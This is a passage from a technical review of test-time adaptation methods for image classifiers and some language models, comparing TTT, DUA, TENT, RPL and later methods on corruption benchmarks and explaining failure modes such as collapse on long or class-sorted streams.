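RPL beat entropy minimisation on six of the seven networks, by about one point each time. The ResNet-50 results varied by a few hundredths of a point between random seeds, so the difference is real but small. Tuning mattered more than the choice of loss. The original TENT scored 53.5 with a ResNet-50. Rusak and colleagues improved on this by 1.9 points by tuning entropy minimisation, and by a further 1.1 by switching to RPL.

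Updating only the normalisation statistics didn't help the network pre-trained on 3.5 billion images, but both gradient methods cut its mCE by almost 11 points, so adaptation can evidently help even after extensive pre-training.

RPL also did well on ImageNet-R, a set of drawings and other renditions, where it cut a ResNet-50's error from 63.8% to 54.1%, compared with 56.1% for entropy minimisation. It barely helped on ImageNet-A, whose photographs were chosen because a ResNet-50 gets them wrong, since every pseudo-label starts out wrong and reweighting cannot correct it. That network's accuracy went from zero to 0.13%, which is about chance.

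With a ResNet-18 at the highest severity of ImageNet-C, RPL had an average error of 61.9%, against 66.3% for online TTT. RPL had a lower error on 14 of the 15 corruptions, but on contrast its error was 93.2%, against 64.7% for TTT. The comparison somewhat favours RPL, which used batches and four passes over the data, while TTT processed one image at a time in a single pass.

### Several passes over the test set

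The number of passes over the test images also affects the comparison with entropy minimisation. Rusak and colleagues ran RPL for five passes with the ResNet-50, but stopped entropy minimisation after one because further passes made it worse. Their tuning results show this in mCE on the four extra corruptions, starting from 60.2.

| Learning rate | Method | After 1 pass | After 3 passes | After 5 passes |
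|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | Entropy minimisation | 50.0 | 51.0 | 53.5 |
| 0.001 | RPL | 51.1 | 49.2 | 48.9 |
| 0.01 | Entropy minimisation | 72.5 | 112.9 | 131.2 |
| 0.01 | RPL | 52.5 | 64.2 | 76.3 |

At the lower learning rate, entropy minimisation was ahead after one pass, and RPL overtook it only by continuing to improve over later passes. RPL also performed much better when the learning rate was ten times too high, although it eventually deteriorated too. Its main advantage with this network therefore seems to be stability. A car that processes each frame once would benefit less from the extra passes, but a method that tolerates a badly chosen learning rate would still help. With EfficientNet-L2, RPL was a point better even though both methods made only one pass.

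### Thresholds, refreshes and which parameters to update

Hard pseudo-labelling normally discards images on which the model's confidence is below a threshold. This helped with cross-entropy, reducing the ResNet-50's mCE on the tuning corruptions from 53.8 to 51.9 at a threshold of 50%. RPL, which uses the robust loss, did better without a threshold, scoring 49.7 with every image, compared with 49.9 at a threshold of 50% and 51.8 at 90%. The multiplier p^q already reduces the influence of low-confidence images, and discarding them loses what the model could still learn from them.

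Rusak and colleagues also varied how often they refreshed the teacher. The mCE was 54.0 with a teacher that never changed, 49.7 with one refreshed after each pass, and 49.2 with one refreshed after every step. A fixed teacher repeats the source model's mistakes, while a refreshed one can correctly label an image on the second pass that it got wrong on the first.

The choice of which parameters to update made a larger difference. Updating only the affine parameters gave 48.9, updating the full network gave 51.5, and updating only the last layer gave 60.2, no better than new statistics. A vision transformer did better with all weights updated, improving from 62.3 to 43.5 on the usual 15 corruptions, compared with 51.8 for affine updates. That experiment used a soft-label method called DINO instead of RPL, so it suggests that transformers need broader updates but doesn't show how well RPL would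 do with them.

Networks with group normalisation gained very little. One small network's error on CIFAR-10-C fell from 25.8% to 15.1% with batch normalisation, but only from 18.6% to 18.4% with group normalisation. Much of RPL's improvement on corruptions therefore depends on having batch-normalisation layers to adapt.

Adaptation also made the models overconfident. The average gap between stated confidence and actual accuracy, called the expected calibration error, rose from 2.3 to 10.6 percentage points for a ResNet-50 on ImageNet-C. (The paper gives identical figures for RPL and entropy minimisation at every severity, which looks like a copying error, but both losses reward confidence and a rise is what one would expect.)

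### A theory of when the scores survive

Rusak and colleagues used a linear classifier with two classes and two data points to try to explain how these losses behave. The classifier gives each image x a score s, which the sigmoid function turns into a probability σ(s/τ) = 1/(1 + e^(−s/τ)). A low temperature τ pushes this probability towards 0 or 1, and a high one pushes it towards a half. The teacher has temperature τₜ and the student τₛ.

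The main idea is already visible with one data point and a teacher that copies the student at every step. If the labels are constants, training changes the score at the rate

ds/dt = (‖x‖²/τₛ) · [σ(s/τₜ) − σ(s/τₛ)]

Near zero, σ(s/τ) is about ½ + s/(4τ), which gives

ds/dt ≈ (‖x‖²/4τₛ) · (1/τₜ − 1/τₛ) · s

The score grows away from zero if τₛ > τₜ and shrinks towards zero if τₛ < τₜ. The labels must therefore be sharper than the student's predictions, or the student gradually loses its ability to tell the classes apart. For entropy minimisation, where the gradient also passes through the teacher, the bracket becomes 2/τₜ − 1/τₛ and the condition for growth relaxes to τₛ > τₜ/2. Rusak and colleagues prove the same two conditions for their two-point model, and runs on CIFAR-10-C with many combinations of temperatures broadly matched them.

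Hard labels correspond to τₜ close to zero, so they satisfy the condition. Entropy minimisation with both temperatures at 1 also satisfies it. Soft labels with equal temperatures are on the boundary, where nothing changes, which is consistent with the poor results for soft labels.

But the theory covers only one kind of failure, in which all scores shrink to zero. It does not rule out a model becoming very confident in the same class for every image, and the runs that reached an mCE of 131.2 used temperatures that are safe according to the theory. The theory also doesn't include q, so it can't explain why RPL beats entropy minimisation on large datasets.

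### ImageNet-D

To test adaptation on harder shifts, Rusak and colleagues built ImageNet-D from an existing collection of pictures in six styles. They matched 164 of its classes to ImageNet's. For a picture labelled "bird", for example, they accepted a prediction of any of ImageNet's 39 bird classes. The table gives error rates before and after RPL, with settings tuned on ImageNet-C.

| Style | ResNet-50, source | ResNet-50, RPL | EfficientNet-L2, source | EfficientNet-L2, RPL |
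|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real photographs | 40.1% | 37.3% | 29.2% | 27.9% |
| Paintings | 65.1% | 57.8% | 42.7% | 40.9% |
| Clip art | 76.0% | 63.6% | 45.0% | 37.9% |
| Sketches | 82.0% | 73.0% | 56.4% | 51.5% |
| Infographics | 89.6% | 85.1% | 77.9% | 94.3% |
| Quick drawings | 99.2% | 99.8% | 98.4% | 99.4% |

RPL helped both networks on the first four styles. On infographics it made EfficientNet-L2 much worse, which cancelled out its other gains. The mean domain error, which divides by AlexNet's errors in the same way as mCE, was 67.2 for this network before and after adaptation. (For the ResNet-50 the paper reports a fall from 88.2 to 76.1, but its own formula applied to the errors above gives about 81.)

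Rusak and colleagues suspect that pseudo-labels are too poor to be useful when the initial error is very high. That fits the results on quick drawings, but the ResNet-50 started with a higher error than EfficientNet-L2 on infographics and still improved. The kind of mistake may matter as well. The unadapted ResNet-50's most common predictions included "comic book" for clip art, "website" for infographics and "envelope" for sketches. These labels describe the style of the picture instead of the object in it. Because the same wrong label recurs across many images, training on it can strengthen the error.

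Shifts that mix many sources were also difficult for RPL. On satellite images from a mixture of regions, accuracy fell from 52.9% to 52.1%. RPL did better on tissue images from a hospital that was not in the training data, where it raised tumour-detection accuracy from 63.1% to 91.0%, although new statistics alone reached 88.0%.

### Smaller tests on CIFAR

Entropy minimisation usually did better than RPL on small datasets. Rusak and colleagues' lowest error on CIFAR-10-C was 8.5% with entropy minimisation and 9.0% with RPL, on the same network. Cong, He and colleagues (2023) found the same with a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, in *Test-Time Poisoning Attacks Against Test-Time Adaptation Models*. They adapted the network to 40 batches of 200 benign (unmodified) images in a single pass, then measured its accuracy on 1,000 other benign images.

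| Test images | Frozen model | RPL | TENT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 93.0% | 91.8% | 92.1% |
| Glass blur | 58.1% | 64.9% | 68.3% |
| Fog | 64.8% | 84.0% | 85.4% |
| Contrast | 19.2% | 83.6% | 84.3% |

TENT was ahead in all four rows, though only the gap on glass blur is large for a test set of this size. Cong and colleagues attribute TENT's lead to the narrower range of RPL's loss, which would also explain why RPL lost less accuracy than TENT when they poisoned the stream. With smaller gradients, RPL learns less from each batch, whether clean or poisoned. This would reduce accuracy more in a single pass over the data, as it did for the ResNet-50 on ImageNet-C. Smaller gradients are probably not the only reason for TENT's lead, because entropy minimisation still did better when Rusak and colleagues tuned both methods on small datasets.

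### Making the labels better

RPL reduces the influence of doubtful labels but doesn't correct them. Much of the later work is on identifying wrong labels or producing better ones.

Confidence alone is a poor way to select reliable predictions. In *Dual Strategies for Test-Time Adaptation*, Nguyen Phuong, Nguyen The Minh and colleagues (2026) examined the images that DeYO, the entropy-based method mentioned earlier, selects as reliable. DeYO used only about 14% of the images in ImageNet-C, and across four datasets just 60–70% of the selected images had correct predictions. Their method, DualTTA, alters each image in two ways. It shuffles the image's patches, which destroys the object but keeps the texture, and it changes the mean and spread of the image's early features, which alters the style but keeps the object. If a prediction stays the same after the shuffling but changes with the style,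 DualTTA treats it as probably wrong and raises its entropy. In principle, this should detect predictions based on style, such as when a network labels every piece of clip art a comic book.

*FogTTA* (2026), which adapts an object detector to foggy scenes, uses only the predicted boxes above a confidence threshold as labels. Raising the threshold removes more false detections but also discards more real objects.

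Several methods improve a label by using more than one prediction. *USE* (2026) averages predictions over lightly and heavily altered versions of an image. For models that match images to text, this gave more accurate pseudo-labels than existing methods. *CLIPTTA* (2025) uses a loss in which the other images in the batch contribute to each image's gradient, so the gradient can point away from a wrong pseudo-label. Niu and colleagues also describe methods that use a separate large model, such as GPT-4o, as the teacher. This most directly addresses the problem of a model learning from its own labels, but it requires running the larger model.

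Robustness tests with artificial noise may make these methods look better than they are. *SloMo-Fast* (2025), which uses two teachers, flipped up to 40% of its pseudo-labels at random and lost accuracy more slowly than TENT and several newer methods. Random flips are close to the evenly spread mistakes that robust losses can handle, whereas a classifier's real mistakes tend to be concentrated in particular classes. Pseudo-labels also add little in some applications. *An Investigation of Test-time Adaptation for Audio Classification under Background Noise* (2025) found that the pseudo-label loss made only a limited contribution to CoNMix, a method with several losses.

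In *Controlling Temporal Pseudo-Label Marginals for Stable Online Test-Time Adaptation*, Amar and Lindenbaum (2026) address the tendency of mistakes to favour a few classes. Their teacher is a moving average of the student, so it changes more slowly than RPL's. They add SCALAR, which stores the teacher's 1,024 most recent predictions on ImageNet-C and rescales them until every class has roughly the same total probability. The rescaling can change an image's most probable class, so it can correct a label as well as soften it.

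On ordinary ImageNet-C streams, SCALAR reduced a vision transformer's error from 38.1% to 36.1%. Amar and Lindenbaum then built streams that badly violated the assumption that classes are equally common, with 50 of the 1,000 classes supplying about 84% of the images. With fast adaptation, the average error was 48.1% with SCALAR and 86.8% without it, and two of the three runs without it collapsed. With slow adaptation, which was stable even without SCALAR, adding it raised the error from 47.5% to 49.1%.

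## What is updated, in what order, and how long the change lasts

Besides their losses, TTT, DUA, TENT and RPL differ in whether they can run on one image at a time, whether the update from an image is used to classify that same image, and how much of that update remains in the network when the next image arrives. The table describes their usual forms.

| | TTT | DUA | TENT | RPL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
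| Signal | Rotation angle chosen by the system | Mean and variance of each channel | Entropy of the predictions | Most probable class, treated as a label |
| What changes | Feature extractor | Normalisation statistics | γ and β, plus the statistics | γ and β, usually plus the statistics |
| Gradient | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Input unit | One image, in altered copies | One image, in altered copies | Batch of different images | Batch of different images |
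| Change to training | Second head, trained jointly | None | None | None |
| Order | Update, then predict | Update, then predict | New statistics, predict, then update γ and β | Same as TENT in a single pass |
| Persistence | Discarded after each image (standard) or kept (online) | Kept | γ and β kept, statistics replaced with each batch | γ and β kept |

The last row depends as much on the operator as on the method. Liang and colleagues distinguish between adaptation that predicts each batch independently and online adaptation, where earlier batches help with later ones. They note that a method designed for independent batches can also run online if the system reuses what it learned. The order can change too, as when Wang and colleagues gave TENT a second pass over the test images.

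### Four foggy images in a row

Suppose the sign classifier receives four foggy images, A, B, C and D. One channel in its first normalisation layer had a mean of 5 in clear weather, but its means on these images are 2.4, 2.8, 2.2 and 2.6. TENT and RPL use batches of two here to keep the example short, although real batches should be much larger. TTT has no stored mean to update because its version of the classifier uses group normalisation.

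| After image | Standard TTT | Online TTT | DUA | TENT and RPL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Ten steps, prediction, reset | One step, kept | Stored mean is 4.74 | No change, waiting for B |
| B | Ten steps from the source model, reset | Two steps in total | Stored mean is 4.56 | Predictions for A and B with mean 2.6 and the source γ and β, then one step on γ and β |
| C | Same again | Three steps in total | Stored mean is 4.35 | No change, waiting for D |
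| D | Same again | Four steps in total | Stored mean is 4.21 | Predictions for C and D with mean 2.4 and the γ and β learned from A and B, then a second step |

TENT therefore classifies C and D with a mean of 2.4 computed from C and D themselves, but with γ and β from the earlier update on A and B.

DUA's stored mean is still much closer to 5 than to the foggy average of 2.5, but even a partial correction helps. In the CIFAR-10-C experiments by Mirza and colleagues, the error fell from 49.2% to 36.4% after five images and to 27.2% after 100. More than half of the eventual improvement came from the first five images, when about 63% of the weight was still on the source statistics.

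Waiting for a batch also takes time. Wang and colleagues used batches of 64 on ImageNet. A camera that records 30 frames a second needs 2.1 seconds to fill one, during which a car at 60 miles per hour travels about 57 metres. The system could avoid this delay by departing from standard TENT and classifying each frame with statistics from the previous batch. Nado and colleagues found that reusing frozen statistics worked almost as well.

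### After the fog lifts

Now suppose the next images are clear. Standard TTT has already discarded its changes, so the foggy images no longer affect it. Online TTT starts from an extractor that has taken four steps on foggy images. If the next image has a mean of 5, DUA's stored mean rises only from 4.21 to 4.27. TENT gets suitable statistics as soon as it receives a batch of clear images, but it still uses the γ and β it learned from foggy ones.

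Rusak and colleagues measured the effect of those leftover parameters. They adapted a ResNet-50 to corrupted ImageNet images, then tested it on clean images using the correct statistics for clean images, which isolated the effect of γ and β. The unadapted model had an accuracy of 74.2%. After adaptation to the mildest corruptions, accuracy was 74.3% with entropy minimisation and 74.7% with RPL, so the leftover changes did no harm. After adaptation to the most severe corruptions, accuracy was 68.0% and 69.8% respectively, so both methods had made the model somewhat worse on clean images.

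Benchmark figures collected by Maharana and colleagues show a similar effect when the corruptions in CIFAR-10-C follow one another without a reset. Using test-batch statistics alone is a useful comparison because it carries nothing over between batches. On Gaussian noise, the first corruption, TENT had an error of 24.8%, against 28.1% for test-batch statistics. On the twelfth, reduced contrast, TENT's error was 20.3%, against 12.6% for test-batch statistics. Over the whole sequence, TENT averaged 20.7% and test-batch statistics averaged 20.4%, so TENT's early advantage had disappeared. RPL averaged 17.1%. These figures come from several studies, so small differences between methods may not mean much.

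With DUA, the operator can also adapt the model on a few images and then freeze it. Mirza and colleagues never used more than 100 images, because more brought no further improvement. A frozen model always gives the same output for the same image, which makes it easier to test. But a model frozen after adapting to fog keeps those statistics when the weather clears, until a person or an automatic check restarts the adaptation. Maharana and colleagues describe recent work on such checks, in which the system updates the model only when it detects a substantial shift.

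TTT can either reset the model after each test input or keep the accumulated updates. Sun and colleagues recommend the online version, which keeps them, if the shift stays the same or changes smoothly. In *Towards Stable Test-Time Adaptation in Dynamic Wild World*, Niu, Wu and colleagues (2023) argue that episodic methods, which reset the model, achieve limited gains when there are many test images because they cannot use what they learned from earlier ones.

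Jhawar and Wang (2026), in *When is Test-Time Adaptation Identifiable From Unlabeled Evidence?*, show that a system cannot always tell from the unlabelled images whether to adapt at all. They start with a simple Gaussian model in which the system either leaves the mean alone or recentres it on the batch.

A short calculation gives the basic trade-off. Suppose a shift moves a channel's mean by δ, its values have standard deviation σ, and the batch supplies n independent values. Leaving the mean alone gives a squared error of δ². Recentring replaces this with the sampling error of the batch mean, which is σ²/n on average. Recentring therefore wins only if

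|δ| > σ/√n

With σ = 2, the shift must exceed 0.5 when n = 16, but only 0.25 when n = 64. Jhawar and Wang find the same dependence on 1/√n.

Even a perfect selection rule fails if two situations produce the same evidence but require different actions. Jhawar and Wang changed only how the deployment was structured, using CIFAR-100-C and DomainNet-126, a collection of images in several styles. This could reverse which action was best without changing evidence that ignored the order of the images. For example, daily averages would not distinguish a car that drives through one long bank of fog from one that keeps passing in and out of fog. A system that also recorded the order could distinguish them, but it might still miss other relevant differences.

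### One shared model or many private ones

How far an update spreads also depends on who uses the updated copy. If a company runs one continually adapted classifier on a server for a thousand drivers, some drivers' foggy images change the γ and β values used to classify images from a driver in the desert. If each car has its own copy, only that car's images affect it. Cong and colleagues assume the shared arrangement in their poisoning experiments, where benign and malicious images reach the same model. They use the online version of TTT.

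Keeping separate parameters for each driver takes little storage if the method changes few of them. A ResNet-50 has about 53,000 affine parameters, which take about 0.2 megabytes as 32-bit numbers, compared with about 100 megabytes for the entire network. (Rusak and colleagues list 5.3k, which looks like a tenfold error.) A server could store a separate γ and β for every driver and load them when that driver's images arrive. TTT changes a large part of the feature extractor, so private copies would take far more space.

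But separate parameters do not fully separate the users. If the server puts two drivers' images in the same batch, TENT computes one mean and variance from both, so each driver's images affect the other's predictions. Resetting the model after every batch does not prevent this. To isolate the drivers, the server also has to keep their images in separate batches, but then each driver's batches fill more slowly and each private model learns from fewer images.

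### Transformers and other networks without batch normalisation

Xiao and Snoek sort test-time adaptation methods by what they adapt: the model's weights, the inference procedure, the normalisation, the input image or the prompt. DUA cannot be used on a network without batch-normalisation layers, but most of these options remain available.

A vision transformer cuts an image into patches and represents each patch by a list of features called a token. Layer normalisation standardises each token using the mean and variance of that token's own features, so it undoes some shifts without any adaptation. For example, a token with features 2, 4 and 6 standardises to −1.22, 0 and 1.22. If fog halves all three features, the result is the same. But if it halves only the last one, the token becomes 2, 4 and 3, which standardises to −1.22, 1.22 and 0.

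Layer normalisation can't repair this second kind of change by itself, but a method can partly compensate for it by using gradient descent to adjust the layer's γ and β for each feature. *MixTTA* (2026) describes TENT's update in the same form for batch, group and layer normalisation, with one scale and one shift per channel that apply to every token. These parameters can't combine information from different channels, so *MixTTA* adds a low-rank mixing step that can.

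Niu, Wu and colleagues found that the greater stability of group and layer normalisation extends to small batches and uneven class proportions, though TENT could still collapse under severe shifts. Their own method, SAR, also updates the affine parameters but makes two changes to the entropy loss. It skips images whose entropy is above a threshold, and it minimises the worst entropy within a small distance ρ of the current parameters θ:

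min over θ of [ max over ‖ε‖ ≤ ρ of H(x; θ + ε) ]

SAR first moves the parameters a distance ρ in the direction that raises the entropy fastest. It computes the gradient there, then applies that gradient to the original parameters. This favours flat regions of the loss, where one bad update does less damage. SAR has to compute a second gradient for the images it keeps.

Maharana and colleagues are more pessimistic about TENT on transformers. They base this on results for SegFormer, a transformer that labels every pixel in a street scene, over ten rounds of fog, night, rain and snow. The scores measure the overlap between predicted and correct regions.

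| Method | Mean overlap |
|---|---|
| Source model | 56.7 |
| New batch-normalisation statistics | 55.3 |
| TENT | 54.2 |
| CoTTA | 59.3 |
| Hybrid-TTA | 62.2 |

CoTTA trains the model on predictions from a slowly changing teacher, and Hybrid-TTA chooses how much of the model to fine-tune for each image. Maharana and colleagues say that TENT and re-estimated statistics fail because SegFormer uses layer normalisation, and they call this a structural result that would hold on any benchmark. That seems too strong. If the network had no batch-normalisation layers, re-estimating their statistics would leave the score at exactly 56.7. The score fell to 55.3, so SegFormer seems to have at least one such layer, probably in the part that produces the final map.

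TENT can also update layer normalisation, as *MixTTA* explains. Rusak and colleagues improved a transformer considerably by changing only affine parameters, though they used a different loss. TENT's poor score here may be at least partly due to running ten rounds without a reset. The result is still a good reason to test TENT on a particular transformer before using it, and it supports the narrower claim that methods based on batch statistics do not transfer.

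Forward-only adaptation (FOA), a method from 2024, uses no gradients. It adds a few adjustable vectors, called prompts, to the transformer's input and leaves the weights unchanged. For each batch, the system tries many candidate prompts and scores each one by the entropy of the predictions and by how far the features lie from statistics recorded on a few source images. It then generates new candidates near the best ones, which is a form of evolutionary search. Because it needs no gradients, FOA suits chips that can run a network but not train it. Maharana and colleagues say it needs much less computation and loses a modest amount of accuracy, but every candidate needs its own pass through the network, so the main saving is probably in memory.

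### Prompts and caches for CLIP-type models

CLIP has one encoder for images and another for text. To classify a sign, it encodes the picture and a sentence for each class, such as "a photo of a stop sign", and chooses the sentence whose encoding is most similar to the picture's. The prediction depends on the text encodings too, so an adaptation method can change those as well as the image encoder.

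Test-time prompt tuning (TPT), which Shu and colleagues introduced in 2022, adjusts the words around the class name. More precisely, it adjusts the vectors that represent those words, so the result need not correspond to any real sentence. For each image, the procedure is:

1. Make many randomly cropped and altered views of the image.
2. Classify every view and keep only the most confident ones.
3. Average the predictions of those views.
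4. Change the prompt vectors by gradient descent to lower the entropy of the average.
5. Classify the original image with the new prompt, then restore the old prompt.

TENT averages the entropies of separate predictions, whereas TPT takes the entropy of an averaged prediction. Suppose one view of an image gives 100% to "stop" and another gives 100% to "give way". Each prediction has zero entropy, so TENT's loss would be zero. The average is 50% for each class, with an entropy of 0.69, so changing the prompt can still lower TPT's loss. That loss is low only when the views agree and the predictions are confident, which is how TPT can learn from a single image.

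TPT is episodic, so one image cannot affect the next, but it repeats the heavy computation for every image. To reduce this computation, *Position Aware Layer Queries for Test Time Training in Vision Language Models* (2026) runs CLIP once per image and trains a much smaller network to imitate CLIP's features at each location. The repeated updates affect only the small network, which then supplies the image features to compare with CLIP's text encodings. The system resets its weights before the next image.

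Some recent methods combine TPT's altered views with TENT's choice of parameters. *When Can Test-Time Adaptation Help Zero-Shot CT Vision-Language Models?* (2026) adapts a model that compares three-dimensional CT scans with descriptions of abnormalities. Its method, CARVE, makes several slightly altered versions of a scan and keeps the fixed fraction with the lowest entropy. A scan can show several abnormalities at once, so CARVE also estimates how many are present instead of pushing all the probability onto one. It updates only the affine parameters in selected transformer blocks and resets them for every scan.

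TDA, a training-free adapter for CLIP that Karmanov and colleagues introduced in 2024, changes no parameters. As Maharana and colleagues explain, it keeps a positive cache of confident predictions and a negative cache that helps suppress unreliable ones. It adjusts the class scores for each new image by comparing the image's features with the stored features.

For example, suppose CLIP scores a foggy sign at 2.0 for "stop" and 2.3 for "give way". The positive cache holds two stop signs, each with a similarity of 0.9 to the new image, and one give-way sign with a similarity of 0.2. If the system adds half of each similarity to the matching class, the scores become 2.9 and 2.4, and the prediction changes to "stop". TDA works on the same principle but uses a more elaborate weighting.

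Frozen weights do not guarantee independent predictions, because the cache persists between images and a wrong entry can affect later ones. An operator who wants separate state for each user has to separate the caches too.

### Weights that change inside language models

In language models, the unit of adaptation is often a text or a set of questions, not a batch of images. Test-time training layers, or TTT layers, which Yu Sun and other researchers proposed in 2024, turn the update into part of the network's normal operation. Many language models store information about every earlier token, a token here being a word or part of one. A TTT layer instead stores what it has read in the weights W of a small inner model, and takes a gradient step on them as it reads:

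Wₜ = Wₜ₋₁ − η∇ℓ(Wₜ₋₁; xₜ)

The loss ℓ measures how well the inner model can reconstruct one representation of the token xₜ from another. With a single weight, the loss might be (Wk − v)², where k is the input and v the desired output. If k = 1, v = 3 and W starts at 0, the gradient is −6, so a step with η = 0.25 moves W to 1.5. Another step on the same pair moves W to 2.25, so the inner model's output for an input of 1 gradually approaches 3.

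The layer first updates its inner weights, then uses them to produce its output for the current token, as in TTT for images. Developers train the rest of the network with these updates running, so it learns to use them. The inner weights return to a learned starting value for each new text, and the network's other weights stay fixed during use, so one user's text need not affect another's.

Test-time reinforcement learning, which Zuo and colleagues introduced in 2025, changes the model's ordinary weights. The system samples many answers to each question in an unlabelled set. It treats the most common answer as correct, rewards the samples that agree with it, and updates the model to make such answers more likely. If six of ten attempts at a mathematics problem give 12, those six get a reward of 1 and the other four get 0.

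This is close to RPL, but it uses a majority vote instead of the model's single most probable class. The vote can be more reliable than one attempt, but if 12 is wrong, the update reinforces the mistake. The changes accumulate over the set of questions, and the operator decides whether to keep the new weights afterwards. The method is therefore closer to a short period of extra training than to TTT layers, whose changes last only for one text.

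### Evidence of use in products

There is little published evidence that any commercial product uses TTT, DUA, TENT or RPL. Cong and colleagues write that autonomous driving already uses test-time adaptation, but they cite the DUA paper by Mirza and colleagues, which used only recorded driving scenes. That paper shows that adaptation could be useful in a car, but it doesn't show that any carmaker has installed it.

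Research papers are also weak evidence that companies don't use test-time adaptation, because companies do not usually publish how they update their models. A manufacturer could re-estimate normalisation statistics in a camera without customers or researchers knowing. Still, researchers describe deployment as a problem to solve. Niu, Wu and colleagues wrote in 2023 that unstable updates were often a key obstacle to it. *Tempora*, from 2026, also treats deployable adaptation as a goal. In its more than 750 tests with time constraints, methods often ranked differently than they did without the constraints, and some took more extra time than their gains in accuracy could justify.

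Maharana and colleagues add that the standard tests present corruptions one at a time in a fixed order, whereas a deployed camera may meet several changes at once, including a new sensor, different class proportions and objects the model has never seen.

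## How adaptation fails without an attacker

A system that keeps its updates can become less accurate than the frozen source model even when every input is benign. As part of their poisoning study, *On the Adversarial Risk of Test Time Adaptation*, Su, Li and colleagues (2024) adapted a network to the 15 corruptions of CIFAR-100-C in sequence, with no attack and no reset. The error was 46.23% for the source model, 47.12% for RPL and 60.25% for TENT. On CIFAR-10-C, however, RPL cut the error from 43.81% to 21.00%, and TENT to 19.72%.

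These figures are the baseline for judging any attack on the same stream. If TENT's error is 65% after an attack, the attack added about 5 points, and TENT's ordinary adaptation accounts for another 14. Two of the attacks in the study even lowered TENT's error, to 33.87% and 42.36%, which suggests that ordinary adaptation was already performing badly.

### How one wrong prediction spreads

The worst outcome is collapse, in which the adapted model assigns nearly all inputs to one or a few classes. This can happen to the earlier two-class sign classifier, where a positive score means "stop" and TENT can change only the shift β. Suppose three stop signs in a foggy batch score 3, 2 and 2, and three give-way signs score −2, −2 and 2. The classifier mistakes the last give-way sign for a stop sign with 88% confidence. Suppose also that similar batches keep arriving and TENT keeps taking small steps.

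| β | Signs classified as "stop" | Total push on β |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 of 6 | +0.35 |
| 1 | 4 of 6 | +0.08 |
| 3 | 6 of 6 | +0.51 |
| 5 | 6 of 6 | +0.29 |
| 10 | 6 of 6 | +0.006 |

If the last sign had scored −2, β would have settled at about −0.2 with all six signs correct. The wrong prediction pushes β up instead, which raises every other score because all the signs share β. The two correctly classified give-way signs push β down, and near β = 1 they almost stop the drift. Once β passes 2, their scores turn positive and they push β up too. By β = 10, the classifier would call even a clear give-way sign with a score of −5 a stop sign. The predictions are then so certain that the entropy gradient is almost zero, so TENT can't bring β back down.

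Niu and colleagues, in the paper that proposed SAR, recorded a similar sequence in a ResNet-50 with group normalisation. On Gaussian noise at the highest severity, the network came to predict the same class for every image. As this began, the size of the gradient jumped, then fell to almost zero. At severity 3, the size of the gradient stayed stable and the network worked well.

An operator without labels may not notice that adaptation is failing. *Parameter-free Online Test-time Adaptation* (2022) examined entropy minimisation on batches with little variety. The entropy fell as intended, but accuracy collapsed at two of the three learning rates tested. The size of the weights is no better as a warning. *RDumb* (Press, Schneider and colleagues, 2023) found that the weights grow throughout adaptation but explode only after accuracy has collapsed.

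Several papers, including *RDumb*, use "collapse" for any adapted model that has become less accurate than its source model. This definition is looser because a model can lose accuracy while still predicting many classes.

### Small batches

Batch normalisation gets poor statistics from a small batch, and TENT then takes a gradient step based on the resulting predictions. Niu and colleagues tested this on ImageNet-C at the highest severity, where their unadapted ResNet-50 was 18.0% accurate. When TENT adapted on one image at a time, accuracy fell to 0.1%, which is chance for 1,000 classes. TTT did not have this problem with the same type of network, because it forms a batch from altered copies of each image.

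Other kinds of normalisation help, but they don't remove the risk. When adapting to one image at a time, TENT lowered the accuracy of a ResNet-50 with group normalisation from 30.6% to 21.5%. It raised a vision transformer's average accuracy from 29.9% to 47.7%, but lowered its accuracy on shot noise from 6.7% to 1.0% and on frost from 26.5% to 16.9%.

*In Search of Lost Online Test-time Adaptation* (2023), a survey with its own experiments, tested TENT with layer normalisation on CIFAR-10-C. Results differed a lot between batch sizes of 1 and 16, but much less between 16 and 128. Layer normalisation doesn't use batch statistics, so this sensitivity probably comes from noisy gradients. Smaller batches also give the model more gradient steps for the same number of images, and so more chances to drift.

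### Streams sorted by class

A fixed camera at a junction might see the same sign for an hour. Niu and colleagues tested an extreme version of this by sorting the images of ImageNet-C by class. The table gives accuracy at the highest corruption severity. EATA (2022) and SAR both modify TENT.

| Network | Source model | TENT | EATA | SAR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, batch normalisation | 18.0% | 2.1% | 0.9% | – |
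| ResNet-50, group normalisation | 30.6% | 22.0% | 31.6% | 37.2% |
| Vision transformer, layer normalisation | 29.9% | 47.3% | 49.9% | 58.0% |

The first row is expected from the earlier results on single-class batches, where new statistics removed much of the evidence for the class. The gradient updates add a second problem, which can affect the other two networks. While the stream contains only one class, predicting that class for every input is correct and gives low entropy. The updates can therefore build up a bias towards that class, which does no visible harm until the next class arrives.

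### Long and changing streams

Most benchmarks are too short to show what happens after weeks of use. Press and colleagues built Continuously Changing Corruptions (CCC), which applies two corruptions to every image and gradually strengthens one while weakening the other. They chose the severities so that a frozen ResNet-50 would have about the same accuracy throughout. Each run has 7.5 million images, ten times as many as the usual test, which joins the 15 corruptions of ImageNet-C end to end. The table gives ResNet-50 accuracy on both.

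| Method | ImageNet-C in sequence | CCC, medium difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Source model | 18.0% | 17.3% |
| Test-batch normalisation | 31.5% | 27.9% |
| TENT | 15.6% | 1.4% |
| RPL | 21.8% | 2.7% |
| CoTTA | 34.0% | 7.7% |
| EATA without its penalty | 43.8% | 1.1% |
| EATA | 41.8% | 35.4% |
| RDumb | 46.5% | 38.9% |

RPL, CoTTA and EATA without its penalty all beat the source model on the shorter test but did far worse than it on the longer one. The CIFAR-10-C sequence is shorter still, with 150,000 images, and even TENT looks safe on it, with an average error of 20.7% against the source model's 43.5%. SAR's error is 20.3% and EATA's is 17.8% (Maharana et al.).

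Corruptions can also arrive mixed together. When Niu and colleagues shuffled all 15 types at the highest severity, TENT's accuracy with the batch-normalised ResNet-50 was 2.3%, against 18.0% for the source model. At medium severity, TENT did slightly better than the source model, with 41.1% against 39.7%.

### Inputs from unknown classes

A classifier has to divide its probability among its classes. If the sign classifier has only the classes "stop", "give way" and "speed limit", and a no-entry sign appears, it might give "stop" a probability of 60%. TENT would raise that probability, and RPL would use "stop" as the label. Every possible pseudo-label is wrong for this sign, so improving the model's accuracy on the three classes would not solve the problem.

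Su and colleagues mention work from 2023 on streams that contain new classes, but the standard corruption benchmarks contain none. The error rates above therefore don't measure the effect of new classes. On a real street, a method that does well on CCC could still learn from thousands of meaningless labels it has given to objects from those classes.

### Filters and penalties

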